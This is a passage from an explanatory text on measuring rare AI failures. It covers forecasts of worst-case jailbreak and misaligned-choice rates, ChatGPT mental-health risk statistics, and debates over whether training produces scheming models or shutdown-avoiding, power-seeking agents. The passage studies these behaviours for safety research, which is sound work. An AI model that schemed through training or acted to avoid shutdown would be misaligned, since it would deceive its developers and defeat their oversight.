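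A model can give the same dangerous information in many different sentences, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched the answers for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would produce the term more than half the time.

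They also forecast how often 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. But the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively when no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

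The forecasts were too high about twice as often as they were too low. Whether this is a fault depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways of estimating rare outputs in small models. A method that tended to overestimate did best when they penalised underestimates heavily, while a less biased method usually did best when they penalised both kinds of error about equally. A company deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon may prefer a forecast that tends to be too high, but a company dividing a limited repair budget among many problems may not.

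None of these tests extended the line by more than three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT messages would mean extending it by more than six. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work for larger deployments because the same line needs to be extended only a little further. But the line could be nearly straight over the first three powers of ten and bend over the next three, and nobody would find out until after release.

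### A rare kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their method corrects for the size of the test but not for changes in what people ask. The assumption fails if attackers learn or a new feature brings in new kinds of request. The researchers hope past queries will be representative for many risks, and suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive.

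Even when the assumption holds, a small test can miss a rare kind of query by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If the scores of ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no method that uses only ordinary prompts can forecast them. System B is the extreme case, since a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly give 1,000 elicitation probabilities of zero, so there would be no line to extrapolate.

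Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts from WildChat that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic. They based the score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of eleven open models, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This was a severe test, because each forecast used only 44 prompts. The errors didn't shrink steadily as models got larger.

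With 5,000 test prompts, forecasts of some other quantities, such as the length of replies, were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these quantities level off near a maximum while the line keeps rising. Since forecasts can be too high or too low, a developer can't make them safe by multiplying them by a standard margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum's own solution is to change the model so that the forecast fits it better. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. In their first attempt with the toxic prompts, however, the training made the models answer ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the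 training kept nearly all replies normal but reduced the squared error by a factor of only about three. They also warn that a model trained to improve its risk score may not be any safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

All of these forecasts need elicitation probabilities, and counting failures is a slow way to measure very low ones. In 2026 several groups published faster methods.

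Angell and colleagues used a change of measure, like the one for estimating failure rates in use from public conversations, but applied it to answers instead of prompts. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from the altered model R, and weighted each one by how likely the original model M was to give it:

q(x) = Σ M(y | x) C(x, y) = Σ R(y | x) w(y) C(x, y), where w(y) = M(y | x) / R(y | x)

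If the altered model gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the original would give it once in a million, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

This works only if the altered model misbehaves in roughly the same ways as the original. If it nearly always gives one harmful answer, while the original is more likely to give a different one, most samples will miss the likelier answer and produce an estimate that is too low, and an occasional sample will include it with an enormous weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by training the altered model to produce the rare event while penalising it for straying too far from the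 original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting where they could check the answers best, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. But the models were small and many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of particular tokens, so it is less clear how well the method would work for a complicated failure by an agent.

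Liu and colleagues avoid using an altered model. Their method has the original model write many answers at once and gives each an equal weight to begin with. At intervals it does the following:

1. Sort the unfinished answers into groups, using the model's internal activity as a sign of which are heading towards a failure.
2. Copy answers in groups that have few, and drop some from groups that have many.
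3. Adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same.
4. Let the model continue all the remaining answers.

The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that count as failures. Like RARETRAP, this method reaches a rare failure in stages, but its stages are parts of an answer rather than changes to a prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however one sorts the answers, so bad sorting only makes it less precise. The same samples can also be reused with a different definition of failure, whereas a model altered for one kind of failure may be unsuitable for another.

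In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied unusually hard-to-read stories written by a tiny model trained on children's stories. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at some point, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and tends to keep changes that make the story harder to read. They suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

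Angell and colleagues tried such a combination. They estimated elicitation probabilities for 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, and used 30 percent of the estimates to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request probably had some in both groups. That makes the test easier than predicting the response to a new request. Their method and that of Liu and colleagues require access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models.

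### Random prompts and random answers

A rare failure can come from an unusual prompt or from an unusual answer to an ordinary prompt. Parulekar and Liu studied the first kind. They drew prompts at random and had the model always choose its most likely next token, so every elicitation probability was 0 or 1, as in system B. Their estimates support claims about what share of prompts trigger a failure, but not about how often a prompt that looks safe would fail if the model sampled its tokens.

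The single-prompt methods address the second kind. They support claims about someone who sends the same prompt repeatedly, or about a company whose agent starts work each night from identical instructions. They can't by themselves support a claim about all of a chatbot's users, because such a claim also depends on how often people send that prompt and others like it.

A claim about a whole deployment has to cover both. If a developer wants only the average failure rate and can sample a million answers, the best test is to sample one answer to each of a million different prompts. For system B, this test has a 63 percent chance of revealing a failure, while sampling 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1 percent chance. For system A, both tests have a 63 percent chance. But if the developer wants to know whether a few prompts cause most of the failures, some of the million answers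 have to come from repeating prompts, starting with any that have already failed.

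## Mental-health conversations and the measurement of risk

A failure can also be rare because the conversations in which it could happen are rare. Most people who use ChatGPT never tell it that they want to die or that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, but when someone does, a bad answer may do far more harm than a wrong date in a history essay. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on the update to improve the model's answers to people in distress. It estimated how common such conversations are and how much less often the updated model responds badly in them.

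| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people, out of 800 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Inadequate answers on difficult tests, before and after the update | 73%, then 8% | 23%, then 9% | 50%, then 3% |
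| Fall in the rate of inadequate answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

A journalist could truthfully report three different figures for suicide and self-harm. In a given week, 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Signs of suicidal thoughts appear in 0.05 percent of messages. In conversations chosen for their difficulty, 9 percent of the updated model's answers don't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines.

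The head counts depend on an estimate of ChatGPT's total users. The table uses the 800 million assumed in a German news report, heise's *ChatGPT*. Adding the three head counts together could count the same person more than once, because someone may show signs of more than one problem. The total number of people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

These figures are easy to mix up, as the same heise report did. OpenAI's 0.15 percent was a share of users, but heise gave it as a share of conversations, multiplied it by the number of users, and arrived at 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm. The 1.2 million people must have had at least that many such conversations, and probably more. The 0.05 percent was a share of messages and counted both explicit and implicit signs, while the share of users counted only explicit ones. heise took the 0.05 percent to be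 the more serious cases within the 0.15 percent.

The share of users is larger than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a person for the week. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 800 million people would send about 22 each per week. Signs of psychosis or mania would appear in about 1.75 million messages a week, or roughly three for each of the 560,000 people. If those people write as much as everyone else, most of their messages show no such signs.

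These shares are rough. OpenAI warns that to find most of the relevant conversations, it has to accept some false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases because real cases are so rare.

ChatGPT has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and to more than a billion in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI did not give new shares with either number. If 0.15 percent of users still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.5 million people a week, but the share may have changed along with the users.

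### How often it comes up and how often the model fails

As with the blackmail scenario, the number of failures depends on how often the situation arises and how often the model then fails. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is 1.25 million messages a day out of 2.5 billion. Calculating how many of them get inadequate answers requires the model's failure rate on such messages in real use, but OpenAI published only how much that rate had fallen. A fall of 65 percent could be from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, which would leave about 44,000 inadequate answers a day, or from 0.1 percent to 0.035 percent, which would leave about 440.

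As with OpenAI's other difficult prompts, the real rate of inadequate answers is probably much lower than the 9 percent found in the difficult tests. Using 9 percent in place of the unknown real rate would give more than 110,000 inadequate answers a day, which is probably a large overestimate.

Even the size of the improvement depends on which conversations are measured. For psychosis and mania, the rate of inadequate answers fell by 89 percent on the difficult tests and 65 percent in real use. For suicide and self-harm, it fell by 61 percent on the tests and 65 percent in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, found 39 percent fewer undesired answers about severe mental health symptoms and 52 percent fewer about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians' figures use a different baseline model, so they don't contradict the others.

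OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking failed 21.5 percent of the difficult tests of emotional reliance, compared with 18.8 percent for its predecessor. But in an early trial with real users, the new model did better than its predecessor, with high statistical confidence. Both results can be right, because the difficult tests are typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, and few real users have such conversations.

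Relative changes cause a similar problem in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes an update from May 2026. Safe answers in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent. Failures fell by an eighth if the share of safe answers rose from 20 to 30 percent, but by three quarters if it rose from 60 to 90 percent.

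Outsiders have measured failure rates too, though also on invented conversations. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published tests of 77 AI model versions in conversations with 157 simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for some older ones, including GPT-4o. This is good evidence that models have improved. But multiplying these percentages by OpenAI's 0.07 percent wouldn't show how many people have a chatbot reinforce their delusions each week, because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases and the 0.07 percent is a share of people, not of conversations.

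### Tons of coal and coal miners

Risk researchers have long argued about which denominator to use when measuring risk. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, repeat an example from Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per worker.

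Both trends are possible because

deaths per ton = deaths per worker / tons per worker

If each worker in a hypothetical mine digs three times as much coal as before, and a worker's chance of being killed rises by 5 percent, deaths per ton fall by 65 percent. Kunreuther and Slovic suggest that deaths per ton is a suitable measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, while a union leader may care more about deaths per worker.

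The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a new version gives 40 percent fewer inadequate answers per message, but people like it more and send twice as many messages. The expected number of inadequate answers per person then rises by 20 percent. The developer could truthfully report that the chatbot had become safer per message, even though a doctor whose patients use it could truthfully report that it had become less safe per person.

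Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, concludes that choosing a measure of risk is partly a value judgement. In *The Risk Game* (Slovic, 1997), he compares defining risk to a game whose rules people have to negotiate. He and Kunreuther find that experts tend to equate risk with expected deaths per year, while the public also cares about whether a danger is voluntary, whether people can control it, and who bears it. They think these concerns are legitimate, so people may still disagree about risk even if they all accept the same death statistics.

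The way a risk is presented also affects how people judge it. In an experiment that Kunreuther and Slovic describe, people had to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was the choice of 18 percent when the researchers described the statistics in terms of surviving, and of 44 percent when they described the same statistics in terms of dying. The wording influenced doctors as much as everyone else. OpenAI reported its test results for suicide and self-harm as an increase in compliant answers from 77 to 91 percent. It could also have reported that inadequate answers fell by more than half, from 23 to 9 percent.

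One reply is that the choice of measure becomes much narrower once somebody states the decision they have to make. If a government wants fewer deaths and is choosing between two mines to supply a fixed amount of coal, it should compare deaths per ton, whatever else it values. A worker choosing between two jobs should compare deaths per worker. The National Academies' *Improving Risk Communication* makes the related point that decision makers need to know how much each available option would reduce the hazard.

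Which ChatGPT figure is useful similarly depends on the decision. A health service planning for people whom the chatbot refers to a crisis line needs to know how many people to expect, while a manager hiring staff to review flagged messages needs to know how many messages to expect. An engineer choosing between two models needs their failure rates on the same realistic conversations, and can ignore how common those conversations are unless the choice of model affects this.

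Kunreuther and Slovic would probably accept much of this, because they want people to negotiate the rules within specific decision problems. But someone still has to choose the decision, and the way they describe it can leave out good options. The National Academies cite 1970s studies that compared coal with nuclear power without considering slower growth in energy demand. Likewise, a company that compares two chatbots for people in distress may never consider connecting those people to a human instead. The reply seems mostly right about units of exposure, but it doesn't settle how to compare one kind of harm with another.

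### How bad a failure is

Kunreuther and Slovic ask whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 deaths in one plane crash. People may reasonably care about the difference. Chatbot failures vary even more, from a slightly cold answer to one that encourages suicide, but a failure rate counts them all equally.

Let H be the harm that results from a randomly chosen conversation, on a scale where 0 means none. There are three common ways to describe it:

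- The expected harm, E[H], is the average over all conversations.
- The chance of exceeding a stated harm h is P(H > h).
- The conditional value at risk is the average harm in the worst few percent of conversations. If α is the chosen share and t is the level of harm that exactly that share exceeds, it equals E[H | H > t].

The third comes from finance, where banks use it to describe their losses on the worst days. If many conversations are tied at level t, the calculation includes just enough of them to make up the share α.

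Imagine two chatbots that each respond inadequately to 50 out of 1,000 people in distress. All of chatbot A's bad answers are cold and unhelpful, and each does 4 points of harm. Chatbot B gives 49 slightly clumsy answers that do 1 point of harm each, and one answer that encourages a person to hurt themselves, which counts as 100 points. Suppose these proportions hold in the long run.

| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Safer |
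|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 5% | Equal |
| Expected harm per conversation | 0.2 | 0.149 | B |
| Chance of more than 3 points of harm | 5% | 0.1% | B |
| Chance of more than 50 points of harm | 0 | 0.1% | A |
| Average harm in the worst 5% | 4 | 2.98 | B |
| Average harm in the worst 1% | 4 | 10.9 | A |

B's expected harm is (49 × 1 + 1 × 100) / 1,000. Its worst 1 percent consists of the 100-point answer and nine of the 1-point answers, which average 10.9. The ranking depends on both the measure and the cut-off. B looks safer when the average covers more than the worst 3.3 percent of conversations, and A looks safer when it covers fewer.

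A rule against ever exceeding 50 points suits a regulator who regards some harms as unacceptable, but it doesn't account for how far a failure exceeds the limit. If B's worst answer did 1,000 points of harm instead of 100, its chance of exceeding 50 would still be 0.1 percent, but the average harm from its worst 1 percent of answers would rise from 10.9 to 100.9 points.

The points are a value judgement that stating the decision cannot remove. B has the lower expected harm only if its worst answer counts for less than 151 points, so somebody who thinks that encouraging self-harm is 200 times as bad as a clumsy answer would prefer A. Rankings of real models can also change with the weights, as Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* when they scored ten models on hundreds of kinds of helpful and harmful behaviour in simulated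 conversations.

Even experts who use the same guidelines disagree about which answers are bad. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. They presumably disagreed mostly about borderline answers, so a severity scale might help by giving those answers little weight.

Severe failures are also harder to measure than mild ones. An evaluator who tested B on 1,000 conversations would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no severe failure, and would then measure B's expected harm at about 0.05, a quarter of A's. By the 3/n rule, however, B's severe failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At 100 points each, severe failures at that rate would add 0.3 to the expected harm, which is more than A's total.

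*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for harms too rare to count, based on those used for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors describe the pathways by which an AI system could cause harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each within broad bands, such as a factor of ten. This avoids false precision, but if likelihood and severity are each known only to within a factor of ten, their product, the expected harm, is known only to within a factor of a hundred.

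### Averages and the people most at risk

The average rate of harmful answers across users can fall while the people who most need protection become worse off. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 are in crisis. Each week, it gives a harmful answer to one in ten users in crisis and one in 1,000 of the others. An update then halves the rate for the others but doubles it for users in crisis.

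| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis who get a harmful answer | 150 | 300 |
| Other users who get a harmful answer | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| Share of all users affected | 0.11% | 0.08% |

The overall rate falls by 30 percent, and a company that tracked only that number would think the update had made the chatbot safer. Weighting by severity would help if harmful answers do more damage to people in crisis. But the company would still need to test the chatbot on enough conversations with people in crisis, because a random sample of 1,000 users would include only one or two such people.

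Measures of the worst few percent of conversations don't by themselves show whether the harm falls repeatedly on the same people. The worst 1 percent may contain a few bad answers to each of many people, or many bad answers to the same few. To find out which, one has to add up the harm to each person over some period and then look at the worst-off people.

The choice of period has a large effect. OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning is 0.15 percent of users in a given week, or about 1.2 million people. Over a year, the total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed these signs every week, and about 62 million if different people did each week. The true number is probably somewhere between.

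Suppose the chatbot has a 1 percent chance of seriously failing each of these people in any week when they show the signs, independently from one week to the next. The expected number of failures over the year is 624,000, whether the same people are at risk every week or different people are. If the same people are at risk all year, each has a 41 percent chance of at least one failure, and about 490,000 people are affected, some repeatedly. If different people are at risk each week, each has a 1 percent chance, and 624,000 people are affected once. Someone who wants to reduce the number of victims might consider the first case less bad, while someone who cares most about the worst-off person would consider it much worse.

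Researchers can look for concentrated risk by testing a group separately. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes more than 4,000 test prompts, sent before and after OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. If the accounts were typical and independent, alerts that worked even a quarter of the time would probably have produced at least one, though the test doesn't establish how often alerts fail for all teenagers. The problem would barely affect an average over all of ChatGPT's users.

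The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". A failure rate alone doesn't meet this definition, because it leaves out severity. The definition doesn't specify whether the probability is per message, per person or per year, whose harm to count, how to score it, or how to combine probability with severity. One company could therefore call chatbot A riskier because its expected harm is higher, while another could call chatbot B riskier because its worst answer is more harmful. For systems in its high-risk category, such as some used in hiring or policing, the Act also requires providers to consider whether their product is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Providers therefore have to look beyond the average user, but the Act sets no numerical limit on how much more risk those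 groups may bear.

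## Possible AI goals and counting arguments

The failure rates discussed so far all describe models that already exist. Some of the most serious claims about AI concern models that nobody has trained yet, so there are no conversations to replay or failures to count. For these claims, the probability measure has to range over the models that a training process might produce.

The best-known claim of this kind is about scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a future model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and was trained by the usual methods on long real-world tasks. This figure is a credence, based partly on a rough count of possible goals.

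### More goals lead to scheming

Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it for collecting gold coins, and the model becomes very good at this. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would do well:

- One wants gold coins, as the developer intended.
- One wants something else that nearly always comes with gold coins.
- One wants the reward itself.
- One is a schemer. It wants something in the long run, such as a world full of paperclips, and collects coins because doing well in training helps it gain the power to get there.

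Models that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else. So there are "more" schemers that do well in training, and other things equal, training should produce one. The argument assumes that scheming would help a model reach its long-term goals, and Carlsmith is not sure it would.

He admits that "more" is imprecise. The space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure rather than a count. The networks themselves can be counted, because a network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that a computer stores with finite precision.

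The argument that a model is probably a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers requires the assumption that training is equally likely to produce each possible model. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He is wary of it because the kinds of model differ in ways that could affect training. For example, a schemer has to use some of its reasoning on its long-term plan, which could hurt its performance.

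In his analogy, Bob has gone out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one. If we weight each restaurant equally, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91 percent, but if we weight each cuisine equally, it is 50 percent. And if Bob much prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

The odds of getting a schemer are the product of two ratios:

P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) = (n_S / n_N) × (s_S / s_N)

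Here n_S and n_N are the numbers of schemers and non-schemers that do well in training, and s_S and s_N are the average chances that training produces a particular schemer or non-schemer. In the strict argument, s_S/s_N is set to 1.

Training could easily favor other goals enough to outweigh the greater number of schemer-like goals. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve performance. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, or about 10³⁰ to one. If each step can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel this majority, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

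Carlsmith is persuaded by a vaguer version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them. The number of goals still matters a little. He would give less weight to the possibility that a model plays along with training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that requires one peculiar goal. He describes the hazy argument as unprincipled, and suspects that he may find it convincing partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

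### Why networks do not simply memorise

Belrose and Pope (2024) attack both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by constructing an argument of the same form whose conclusion is known to be false. A network that generalises, meaning that it does well on new examples, has to follow fairly specific rules, while one that only memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, and by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

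One of their examples is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that fit all 992 training problems is about 430 million digits long. Roughly one in every N of those functions also gets at least half of the other problems right, where N is a number with 185 million digits. Yet real networks trained on these problems learn to add.

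Researchers have made networks that memorise their training examples, scoring nearly perfectly on them and no better than chance on others. They did this by rewarding the networks for doing badly on a second set of examples. Many of these networks have weights close to those of normal networks, but ordinary training does not produce them.

Belrose and Pope blame the flaw in counting arguments on the principle of indifference, which gave three answers for Bertrand's chord. They point out that dice obey the principle only because people make them to land on each face equally often. If someone applied it to just two outcomes, scheming and not scheming, the chance of scheming would be 50 percent, however many goals are possible.

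The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed limiting the principle to variables that explain the others. This could rescue the counting argument if a model's goals explain its behaviour, as they would if the model had a slot for a goal and a separate engine for pursuing the goal in it. Belrose and Pope reply that such a design would be inefficient, because the engine would have to keep information that is useful only for goals the model doesn't have. In their view, a goal is just a convenient summary of behaviour, so training doesn't select from a list of goals. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

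The addition example is strong evidence against giving every function equal weight. But it doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1 percent, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence that scheming is rare. An estimate that low requires evidence that training avoids schemers in particular. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it could escape.

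### What the replies defend

Carlsmith replied that it was not unreasonable to expect networks to memorise before anyone had tried training them. If Bob's town has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, counting venues would suggest that he went to the cinema last week. If he in fact played golf, that is hardly a reason to ignore the number of Chinese restaurants when guessing where he ate. To draw a conclusion about scheming from the fact that networks generalise, one has to identify a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Consistency between training and use is not such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. A preference for simplicity could even favour schemers, since their goals can be very simple.

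He also asked what the critics would do without something like the principle of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems natural to spread suspicion widely.

This is a reasonable defence of taking scheming seriously, but it depends on nobody knowing of a force that favours the good outcomes. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about what training favours could quickly overcome it, much as learning that Bob hates Chinese food would in his case.

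Other defenders say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a simple specification leaves more room for details that make no difference. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. One general rule takes 5 bits, and the other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ or 32,768 programs follow that rule. Each of 1,000 memorising functions takes all 20 bits, so only one program carries out each of them. The memorising functions outnumber the general rule by 1,000 to one, but 97 percent of the programs for these 1,001 functions follow the general rule.

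A count over programs or weights can predict that networks generalise. Byrnes thinks it would still predict bad goals, because helpfulness is only one of the many goals a model could have. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against scheming, though perhaps only slightly.

Another participant in the discussion of the essay claims that most goals differ from human values under every measure that seems reasonable. A sceptic in the same discussion responds with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right instead of to get the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the program learned to get the coin. An astronomical number of strange goals would have fitted those levels equally well, but training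 didn't produce them.

This result is encouraging for ordinary mistakes about goals, but it is weaker evidence about scheming because the program was much too simple to scheme. Moving the coin helped because a program that only goes right does badly when the coin is elsewhere. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so more varied training might not expose it.

### Bertrand's paradox again

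In a May 2026 online discussion, a critic restated the objection as a case of Bertrand's paradox. The critic compared describing a possible AI by its goal to describing a chord by its midpoint. Such a description reduces something complicated to a few dimensions, which may badly distort the proportions, just as a flat map can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

A defender answered that the choice of space hardly matters, because minds that value human happiness take up a tiny part of nearly every space. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Most possible DNA strings that would build something as clever as a mouse would presumably build it without legs, but evolution often produces animals with legs. Counting possibilities doesn't show how hard it is to set up a process that reliably selects for a property, which is what matters.

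By the end, the critic and the defender had similar views. The critic agreed that counting provides some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers train models. The defender agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the initial odds.

The defender's claim about nearly every space would answer the paradox well if there were an independent test of which measures are reasonable. Jaynes's formula (1/2)^q gives any answer between 0 and 1, depending on q, so the range of Bertrand's three answers, 1/4 to 1/2, doesn't limit how likely long chords can be. The defender also said that good goals would become likely only if someone built a lot of specific information into the measure. Developers try to do that when they train a model on human writing and on people's judgements of its answers. Whether they put in enough of the right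 information is a question about training.

### What "most reward functions" means

An exact count can have the same weakness. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

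Imagine an agent that can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can settle permanently in either of two other states. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The 3 is on the right in four of the six possible orders, so going right is optimal for two thirds of these reward functions. With 99 states on the right, the share would be 99 percent. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the game is stuck on one final screen if the player dies, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

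"Most" here is defined over families of reward functions, each consisting of one function and every other one that assigns the same rewards to the states in a different order. By the theorem, the option with more possibilities is best at least as often as the other within any such family. The proof pairs each function for which going left is best with one for which going right is best, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the states on the right.

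Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this gives every member of the family equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. That is also the main objection to using the theorem as a forecast, since developers don't choose reward functions at random. If a developer gives the reward of 3 to shutting down, the optimal agent shuts down, no matter how many other reward functions would have kept it running. The count also depends on how one describes the environment. If shutdown by day and shutdown by night are separate states, each side has two states, and the share of reward functions that favour going right falls from two thirds to one half.

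The 2019 theorems cover only optimal behaviour, which trained networks rarely achieve. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the idea to other procedures whose choices someone can redirect by changing a setting. One example procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. It chooses B for five of the six settings, but if its user only ever enters 1, it always chooses A.

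The theorems show that a plain maximiser would often seek power even without the human-like drive that some people think is necessary. A developer who wants to avoid this has to aim for the exceptions, but the theorems don't give the probability that the developer will fail.

### Drawing a trained network at random

Developers draw a network's starting weights at random, usually from a bell curve, so there is a probability measure over networks that nobody has to invent for an argument. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how likely such a draw is to give a network that already behaves like a particular trained one.

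They begin at the trained network's weights and pick a random direction. They then move along it until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by a small fixed amount, and record the distance r. After repeating this for many directions, they combine the distances into an estimate of how much of the starting distribution lies inside the region. They call this the local volume. If all weights in the region were equally likely at the start, it would be proportional to

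average of rⁿ

where n is the number of weights.

With so many weights, the average is very hard to estimate. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction in which r is 1 percent longer contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much to the average. A few unusual directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose use importance sampling to sample more often from directions in which the behaviour changes slowly. This improved their estimates, but the estimates are still much more likely to be too low than too high, and nobody knows by how much.

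Without training, the chance of getting the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language model, is estimated at 1 in 10^(360 million). Training produced that behaviour anyway, against odds far longer than Carlsmith's hypothetical majority of 10³⁰ to one. But training works through differences in performance, so it may not favour either a schemer or an honest model if the two perform equally well.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which they had trained to do badly on held-out images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume. This fits the volume hypothesis, which holds that simple behaviour that generalises well takes up more room among the possible weights, and that training finds regions roughly in proportion to their size. The hypothesis would explain why training doesn't favour memorising even though far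 more functions memorise than generalise, since each memorising function may take up very little room.

For two groups of networks A and B that do equally well in training, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds in much the same way as the formula for schemers:

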